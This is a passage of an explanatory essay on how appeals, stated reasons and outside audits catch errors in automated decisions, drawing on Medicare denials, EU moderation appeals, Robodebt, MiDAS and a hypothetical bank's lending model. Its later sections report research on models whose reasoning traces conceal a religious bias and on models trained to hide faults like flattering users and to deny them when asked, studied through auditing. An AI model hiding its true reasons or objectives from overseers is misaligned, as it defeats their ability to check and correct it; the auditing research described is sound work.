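A very high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. HHS OIG concluded from the 95 per cent figure for nursing facilities that insurers had at first refused some patients necessary care, and it worried about the people who never appealed. A high refusal rate can also be a warning sign. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that the three largest insurers refused two other kinds of care after a hospital stay at some of the highest rates. Investigators could not tell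 from the data alone how many refusals were inappropriate, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care*. Someone would have to read a sample of the case files to find out, including those of people who did not appeal.

### Social media decisions in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to let them complain. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. But platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year in the EU, and nobody knows how many of the unchallenged ones were wrong.

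Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. The largest set of recent results is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions, which took an average of 65 days. It found against the platform in 59 per cent of cases where it could review the content.

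There were only 2,907 such cases. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these default decisions as wins would raise users' success rate from 59 to 88 per cent, but nobody had established whether the platform was wrong in those cases. The centre's decisions are also non-binding, so a user who receives a statement of reasons, makes a valid complaint and wins can remain banned. The centre does not receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions.

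The problem is worst for people who have lost their accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but received the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned 35 per cent of those suspensions. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the content, or sent only the text from the user's profile.

This system has a remedy for mistakes in someone's favour. People who report a harmful post can dispute a platform's decision to leave it up. The centre overturned 63 per cent of such decisions that it reviewed, compared with 52 per cent of decisions to remove content. The remedy works because posts are public and the people they harm can see them, whereas nobody outside the bank can see that it has lent money to someone it should have refused.

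### Errors in credit reports

Credit reports are a closer comparison to the other D. Hart's missed payment. The most informative figures are old, from a study the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, in which 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with a trained helper. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score. About four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change to their report, and roughly 13 per cent of all participants had their score change.

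These people did much better than the customers in the bank example because they had help finding and disputing mistakes. Some of the changes may not have corrected anything, since American agencies must delete information they can't verify, even if it is true. But the study suggests that an hour with someone who knows how to read the file might help Denise more than a better letter. She would still have to ask for that help, and a person who has not been refused credit has little reason to check their file.

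### Do better reasons lead to better appeals?

There seems to be no good evidence yet that more specific reasons have led people to appeal more often or to choose better cases to appeal. In Europe, the Digital Services Act strengthened both the duty to give reasons and the right to complain, so the effects of the two can't be separated by counting complaints.

A new American rule may provide a better test. From 2026, the federal agency that runs Medicare (CMS, 2024) requires many insurers to give a specific reason whenever they refuse prior authorisation for anything other than drugs. One purpose is to help doctors resubmit requests. McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Final Rule Impacts Payers' Approval and Denial Practices* explains that doctors must be able to tell from the reason what to do next. An insurer might cite a plan term or a coverage criterion, or state that the documents did not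 support the treatment.

The 2019 sample suggests how this could help. Some insurers refused advanced scans because the patient had not had an X-ray first, although Medicare's rules did not require one. A doctor can point this out if the refusal mentions the X-ray. Insurers also claimed that documents were missing or inadequate when the reviewers found the existing records sufficient. A doctor would know which page to send if the refusal said "we have no record of physical therapy before March" rather than "the records do not support the request."

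The published figures for 2025 describe decisions made before the rule took effect, so they can't show whether it works. Later figures will also be hard to interpret. Insurers must publish the percentage of refusals they reverse on appeal, but not how many appeals they receive. CMS has proposed to change that. Medicare Advantage insurers already report their appeals separately, so researchers could compare 2025 with 2026. But in 2026 CMS also shortened the time these insurers have to decide, and many insurers had promised other reforms.

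Even a clear change in appeals could be misleading. Appeals might fall because specific reasons help doctors fix and resend their requests, which could lead insurers to correct more mistakes, or because the reasons persuade patients that a wrong refusal is right. The share of refusals reversed on appeal could rise because people choose better cases to appeal or because insurers make worse decisions. An insurer could find out whether specific reasons lead to more corrected mistakes by sending them to a random half of the people it refuses and standard phrases to the rest, then having experts review a sample of cases from both groups, including people who did not appeal.

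People also have to read the reasons. In a trial run of an appeals system on Reddit, 34 banned users received a message giving the reason for their ban, then filled in a form about it. Eleven wrote that they did not know why they had been banned. The researchers then changed the form to require users to copy the reason into it.

### The reviewers' time

The people who hear appeals have reason to worry about making them too easy, because many appeals have no merit and reviewing those leaves less time for the good ones. Delay also harms the people appealing. HealthDay reports that patients usually wait in hospital for five or six days while an insurer considers an appeal about where they should go next.

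*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) tested whether giving users a little extra work could reduce the number of weak appeals. The experiment ran from April to August 2022 on r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with volunteer moderators and more than 29 million members. When banned users appealed, software randomly assigned them to one of two groups. Appeals from 438 users went straight to the moderators. The other 442 users first had to fill in a form that asked what they had done, which rule they had broken, how they would behave in future and which of five sample comments the community should allow.

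| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

The form typically took less than five minutes, but 70 per cent of users gave up. The moderators still granted nearly as many appeals as they did without it. They accepted 32 per cent of the appeals they saw from users who completed the form, compared with 11 per cent of ordinary appeals, and were more likely to reply to those users. Users whose first message resembled successful past appeals were more likely to finish the form, and those who had sent abuse were less likely to.

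This is a good result for the moderators, but it is less certain that the form didn't hurt deserving users. The difference between 48 and 42 could be due to chance, but by a rough calculation, the data are also consistent with the form having eliminated up to half of the successful appeals. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that people whose first language is not English may have found the form harder to complete.

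In this experiment, granting an appeal often also meant forgiving the user. Moderators wanted to see that users understood the rules and regretted breaking them. Someone banned by mistake would have struggled to answer a question about which rule they had broken. A bank that used the same form would ask Denise to explain a missed payment, but her complaint is that she never missed one.

The experiment ended a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The form worked partly because writing a thoughtful answer took effort, and a language model can now write one in seconds. KFF notes that developers are promoting AI tools that help patients and doctors appeal insurers' refusals. AI may also be directing more people to complaints bodies. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints about EU institutions,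 handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264. The Ombudsman attributed the rise partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help. The rise does not show that AI wrote the complaints or that they were weaker than before.

Making appeals easier could correct far more mistakes than giving better reasons, because it would increase the share of people who appeal, which is the smallest share in the bank example. Suppose the bank refused 4,000 of its 10,000 applicants, 400 of them wrongly, and software wrote an appeal against every refusal. If the bank still accepted 60 per cent of the appeals against wrong refusals, it would correct 240 mistakes instead of 6. But at half an hour per appeal, the reviews would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one employee. If the bank hired no one, it would have to rush its reviews, and its staff might start to reject good appeals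 along with bad ones.

The bank could ask for evidence instead of effort. Its form might list the four facts the bank used and ask Denise which one is wrong, what the right figure is and which document shows it. She could tick the missed payment and attach her March bank statement in a few minutes. An AI system could fill in the form for someone with no grounds, but it would have to name a specific error, which the reviewer could check quickly. The form would also need a space for objections to the bank's rules, such as the twelve-month average. No bank statement can prove a rule wrong, and a reviewer would need longer to consider these objections.

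## What outside reviewers see that individuals cannot

A complaint form that lists the bank's four facts helps Denise if one of them is wrong, but not if the bank treats people like her worse than others, because nothing she has received would make her suspect that.

### Two accurate letters

Suppose the bank's language model decides two applications on the same morning. One is Denise's. The other comes from Martin Cole, a porter at the same hospital, who also earns £2,000 a month, repays £550, has been in the job for 20 months and has missed one payment. The bank sends these letters:

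> Dear Ms Hart, Your repayments already take 27.5 per cent of your income, and you missed a payment within the past two years. We are not confident that you could afford a further £9,000.

> Dear Mr Cole, Your repayments take 27.5 per cent of your income, which is within our limit. You missed one payment within the past two years, but your record is otherwise good. We are pleased to lend you £9,000.

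Every statement of fact in both letters is true, and a careful lender could have written either one. Only someone who reads both can see that the bank reached opposite decisions on the same facts. Denise never sees Martin's letter, and Martin has no reason to complain about his.

More detail in Denise's letter would not solve this, because showing that the bank treated her unequally requires comparing her with someone else, and the letter covers only her. A faithful letter could disclose a forbidden ground, such as her religion. But a forbidden ground may work by changing how much weight the model gives to a permitted one, such as her debts, and the letter would then mention only the debts. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, treated the same debt ratio as decisive in one application and minor in another.

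Two letters don't prove a pattern either. Denise lives in Eastfield and Martin in Westbrook, but they also differ in age and sex, and a language model can give different answers to the same file on different runs. Suppose a regulator collects files from people with similar finances and finds that the bank refused 60 per cent of those from Eastfield and 40 per cent of those from Westbrook. With *n* files from each area, the typical size of a gap due to chance is:

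standard error = √[(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n) + (0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n)]

With 10 files from each area, the standard error of the gap is 22 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points means little. With 400 from each, it is 3.5 points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for the same gap. The religious difference in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues was only 3.7 points. If the bank approved about half of its applicants, a regulator would need nearly 1,500 files from each group for a gap of that size to reach twice its standard error.

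Even a large gap might not be caused by the address, since people in Eastfield might have shorter employment records. The regulator can limit the comparison to people with similar records, but it may not have every fact that matters. If it can run the bank's system, it can change the address in Denise's file, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. Repeating this on many files would separate the effect of the address from chance and from other differences between applicants.

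With that kind of access, a reviewer can test a single decision for bias. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) counts a decision as biased if every sufficient explanation for it includes a protected attribute, such as religion. A sufficient explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the result whatever the other facts are. If Denise's debts and missed payment guarantee a refusal for a person of any religion, her refusal is not biased under this test. A reviewer has to search through the possible sets of facts to find this out, while the applicant's letter gives at most one.

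A faulty rule is also easier to spot across many files than in one. Denise can tell that £2,000 understates her present income, but not whether the error came from a bad rule or a careless clerk. A reviewer who read fifty similar complaints could see that the disputed figure was always the twelve-month average.

### Looking for a fault nobody has named

A reviewer with thousands of explanations may still not know what to look for. To study this problem, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on meaningless clues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model meant to judge bone age learned to use the tag.

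Feature attributions usually highlighted the tag on X-rays that had it, but gave no reliable sign of a problem on X-rays that didn't. An engineer would therefore have to suspect the tag already to know which images to check. The attributions also tended to highlight the tag when a sound model wasn't using it, which could cause false alarms. All the methods did poorly at revealing reliance on a blurred background.

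Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. The table shows the median answers for a faulty model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What people saw with the model's predictions | Not told about possible false clues | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
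| Highlighted parts of the image | 3 | 3 |
| How much the model relied on named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team under pressure might well release a model that its reviewers were unsure about. People judged the faulty model unfavorably only when they knew about the false clues and saw the concept-based method. That method measures whether a model relies on a feature the user names, such as stripes, so it can't reveal a feature nobody has thought to test.

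*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) countered that some of these methods may reveal unknown false clues. Its test compares explanations from models that rely on a false clue with explanations from models that don't. A regulator examining a bank would rarely have a version of the bank's model that doesn't rely on the false clue to use for comparison.

People can also miss a very simple fault. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Each person reviewed eight graduates. Some saw little more than the graduate's profile and the prediction, while others also saw accurate but irrelevant material, including charts of the graduate's grades and profiles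 of similar people.

People who saw all of this material went along with 89.3 per cent of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 75.3 per cent in the other groups. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups with more information. Nobody worked out the whole rule. Some participants also learned that the model was 93.7 per cent accurate, but not that predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8 per cent accurate. Reading eight explanations did not help much because none showed what the model would have predicted for the same graduate with a different race. A reviewer who could change only the graduate's race would have found the rule in minutes.

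Some forms of explanation may suit outside review better than others. In a small study of software that detects hate speech, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that people recognised bias more easily when highlighted text showed how much each word mattered but not which way it pushed the result.

Another approach is to do the comparison first and show people the result. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without expertise to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. People showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone, but the charts were only marginally better than recommendations without them. The researchers had balanced the recommendations, so the recommendations themselves may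 account for most of the gain. The researchers also generated the bias figures at random instead of measuring a real model. The experiment suggests that people who decide individual cases can use information about a pattern, but somebody still has to find it for them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find discrepancies in claimants' records and accuse people of fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, the agency treated the silence as proof of deliberate fraud. Some answers also led to a finding of deliberate fraud, even if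 the claimant denied intending to mislead.

The agency's notices explained why it believed it had overpaid someone, but not why it believed they had lied. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo that she had left her job for personal reasons and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. It had found her guilty because she did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account after she had stopped claiming benefits.

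MiDAS had no means of judging anyone's intentions. A faithful notice would have had to read something like "We find that you committed fraud because you did not return our form", and most readers would have seen what was wrong with that. The poor reasons people were given helped to hide the fault. An earlier version of the questionnaire had included facts about the allegation and warned people of the consequences of not replying, but the new one omitted both.

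Several groups uncovered the problem from different evidence. Local television reporters at FOX 17 followed individual claimants, and lawyers sued the state unemployment agency. Staff told the agency's director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. That November, the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice broke federal rules. In April 2016, state auditors reported that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

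Nobody knew the scale of the problem until Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went back through its files. The state eventually reviewed fraud allegations against 49,910 people. Dale (2023), the agency's director, put the system's error rate at 93 per cent in a letter to the state's auditors. The rate was lower but still high in cases where staff had played some part. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 such cases it reviewed, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the problem involved wages that the agency had averaged, much as Denise's bank averages her pay.

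Access to the agency's records also cast doubt on its account of who made the decisions. An agency witness testified that an examiner had found Kristen Mendyk guilty of fraud. A staff member had opened her case, but the computer log marked the steps that decided and closed it as "batch", the label for automatic changes. Those steps happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk could not have learned this from any letter. She also says she never received the agency's letters because she had moved, so a better explanation in them would not have reached her.

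The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later ruled that the forms did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. The court did not decide how much this had harmed each claimant, and the case went to a federal appeals court (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

### Australia, the Netherlands and Arkansas

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, spread welfare claimants' yearly income evenly across fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job could appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, even while properly claiming benefits. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automated government, reports that the scheme produced wrong or inflated debts for more than 600,000 people.

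The first letters asked people to check their income online. In April 2017, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised these letters for being unclear and omitting the scheme's helpline number. People who did not understand that the agency would average their income had little reason to search for old payslips.

A person who knew the method could see the fault in the rule from a single case. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department neither appealed nor abandoned the method, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants could not rely on them. The scheme continued until a test case brought by Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid,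 forced the government to concede in November 2019, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, that debts based on averaging were unlawful. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious carelessness and often demanded a whole year's benefits back over a minor mistake. In a 2017 report on more than 200 families whose payments had stopped in 2014, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for asking parents for evidence without making clear what was missing. Many of the families had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, could see from their files that the authority was treating them as a group, which no parent could have learned from one letter.

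Journalists and members of parliament then obtained internal documents. In 2020, six years after the Eindhoven families lost their payments, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's risk model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of its indicators, and that this was discriminatory. The regulator could discover this because it had the power to investigate the system. The model did not show even the officials who checked its high-risk cases why it had selected them, and some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

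In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could have. Many patients lost hours although their health had not improved, and the nurses who visited could not explain why. Legal Aid of Arkansas noticed the pattern because so many people asked it for help at about the same time. A federal judge ruled that year that the state's notices were inadequate.

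During the litigation, the lawyers and the algorithm's designer examined the state's software and found that it did not properly account for diabetes and that it handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. In 2018, a state judge struck down the rule behind the system because the state had not consulted the public properly. A notice listing the conditions the algorithm had counted might have exposed the diabetes error much sooner, because a patient who knew she had diabetes could have seen that it was missing.

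None of the four governments gave people a clear and complete explanation, so these cases can't show how many faults good explanations would have revealed. They also include only faults that somebody eventually uncovered, and undiscovered faults may be of a different kind. But these cases show how outsiders worked. People first came forward because they knew their own circumstances. Lawyers, journalists or officials then compared those people's cases, and internal records showed what had gone wrong.

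### Why lenders and users miss patterns

Employees see far more decisions than any applicant does, and in Michigan some of them raised the alarm. But a loan officer may prefer not to know. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender making real $10,000 loans. There were 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). An AI system rated one unemployed borrower as low risk and another as high risk, and participants could choose whether to see its prediction and its explanation.

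Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 per cent of participants looked at the AI's prediction, but only about 45 per cent looked at its explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation. When the experiment drew attention to checking for unfairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people on neutral pay. This difference almost vanished when the explanation could not involve race or gender, so a general dislike of reading can't explain it. People who learned that the AI had penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation.

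Participants in a second experiment had no such conflict, but they still undervalued explanations. An AI had rated a borrower as high risk, perhaps because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying for a professional qualification. This made an explanation more useful, because it could show whether the AI had relied on the gap, which would make the rating doubtful. Yet the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose, by 23.7 per cent, only when the experiment led them through this logic. Denise could make the same mistake if she knew about the hospital's payroll failure but did not think to ask whether the missed payment had counted against her.

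Ordinary users can also fail to notice a pattern in a system's mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about science and logic, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student.

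In one experiment, 128 students were not told whether their answers were right. When the assistant disagreed with them in the early conversations, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 83 per cent of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 53 per cent of the time. The students evidently noticed something wrong with many of the false arguments. But on the fifth question, the two assistants persuaded them 90 and 89 per cent of the time. The students had rejected individual false claims without becoming more suspicious of the assistant that made them.

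The students had been unsure about that fifth question, which may have made them easy to persuade, so Jones and colleagues ran another experiment that ended with a question students had answered correctly and with great confidence. Without feedback, 38 per cent of students gave up the right answer after talking to an assistant that had been right every time, and 48 per cent did so after talking to one that had been wrong every time. That difference could be due to chance. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 67 per cent for the accurate assistant and 21 per cent for the inaccurate one. The researchers had planned the comparisons on the last question, but not the analysis of the earlier conversations, so the finding that people reject false claims and still trust their source should be tested again.

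An outside reviewer can provide feedback that individuals lack. A thousand customers may each report one error and think no more about it, but a regulator that collects their complaints and checks the outcomes can calculate how often the system is wrong.

### Whether testing makes reasons unnecessary

A regulator that can run a bank's system on as many files as it likes can test the system without trusting the bank's stated reasons, which the bank has an interest in wording carefully. It can measure who gets loans, change one fact at a time and check later who repaid. Arcuschin and colleagues found the effect of religion this way, when the models' own reasoning traces would have concealed it.

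Research on auditing language models further supports this view. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models that researchers trained to have hidden faults, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit to them when asked. An AI agent that investigated the models did best with tools that sent them varied prompts and examined the replies, though tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped. In an exercise by Marks and colleagues, summarised in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Only the team that couldn't search the model's training data failed. In both projects, the auditors needed evidence other than the model's own account of itself.

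But a tester has to decide what to test. Suppose the bank holds 200 facts about each customer. Testing each fact and each pair, in case two facts matter only in combination, takes 200 + 19,900 = 20,100 tests per file. If the bank says it used only four facts, testing those and their pairs takes 10 tests, and the regulator can spend the rest of its time checking whether the bank's statement is true. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the participants who rejected the faulty model also needed to know about the false clues beforehand.

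Overall results can also be too coarse to show where the problem lies. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes an audit that first measures whether a model treats groups differently, then maps where the differences are largest, for example at particular levels of monthly income. A regulator needs this map to find the cause. The map is itself a sort of explanation, though the auditor produces it rather than the bank.

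Some unfairness may not appear in the decisions at all. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model can pass every standard test of its outputs and still reason unfairly. They propose that people who are alike in every relevant way should have the same chance of receiving any given explanation:

P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

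Suppose a bank refuses equal shares of men and women with the same finances. It tells most of the men to cut their repayments by £150 and most of the women that their "overall profile" is unsuitable. The women are therefore less likely to know how to qualify next time. Checking who got loans wouldn't reveal this difference, but a reviewer who had the letters could see it.

Reasons can also mislead a reviewer, as the charts did in the experiment by Correll and colleagues, and a bank that wanted to hide a fault could choose its reasons to do so. Reviewers should therefore treat the reasons as leads and test them. In Denise's case, a regulator might notice that many complaints came from people with recent pay rises and that their letters all gave a twelve-month average as their income. It could then take 1,000 refusals and recalculate each score from the past six months' pay. If 150 scores rose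 to 600 or more, it could order the bank to reconsider all 150 refusals, including those of people who had read their letters, found nothing wrong and never complained.
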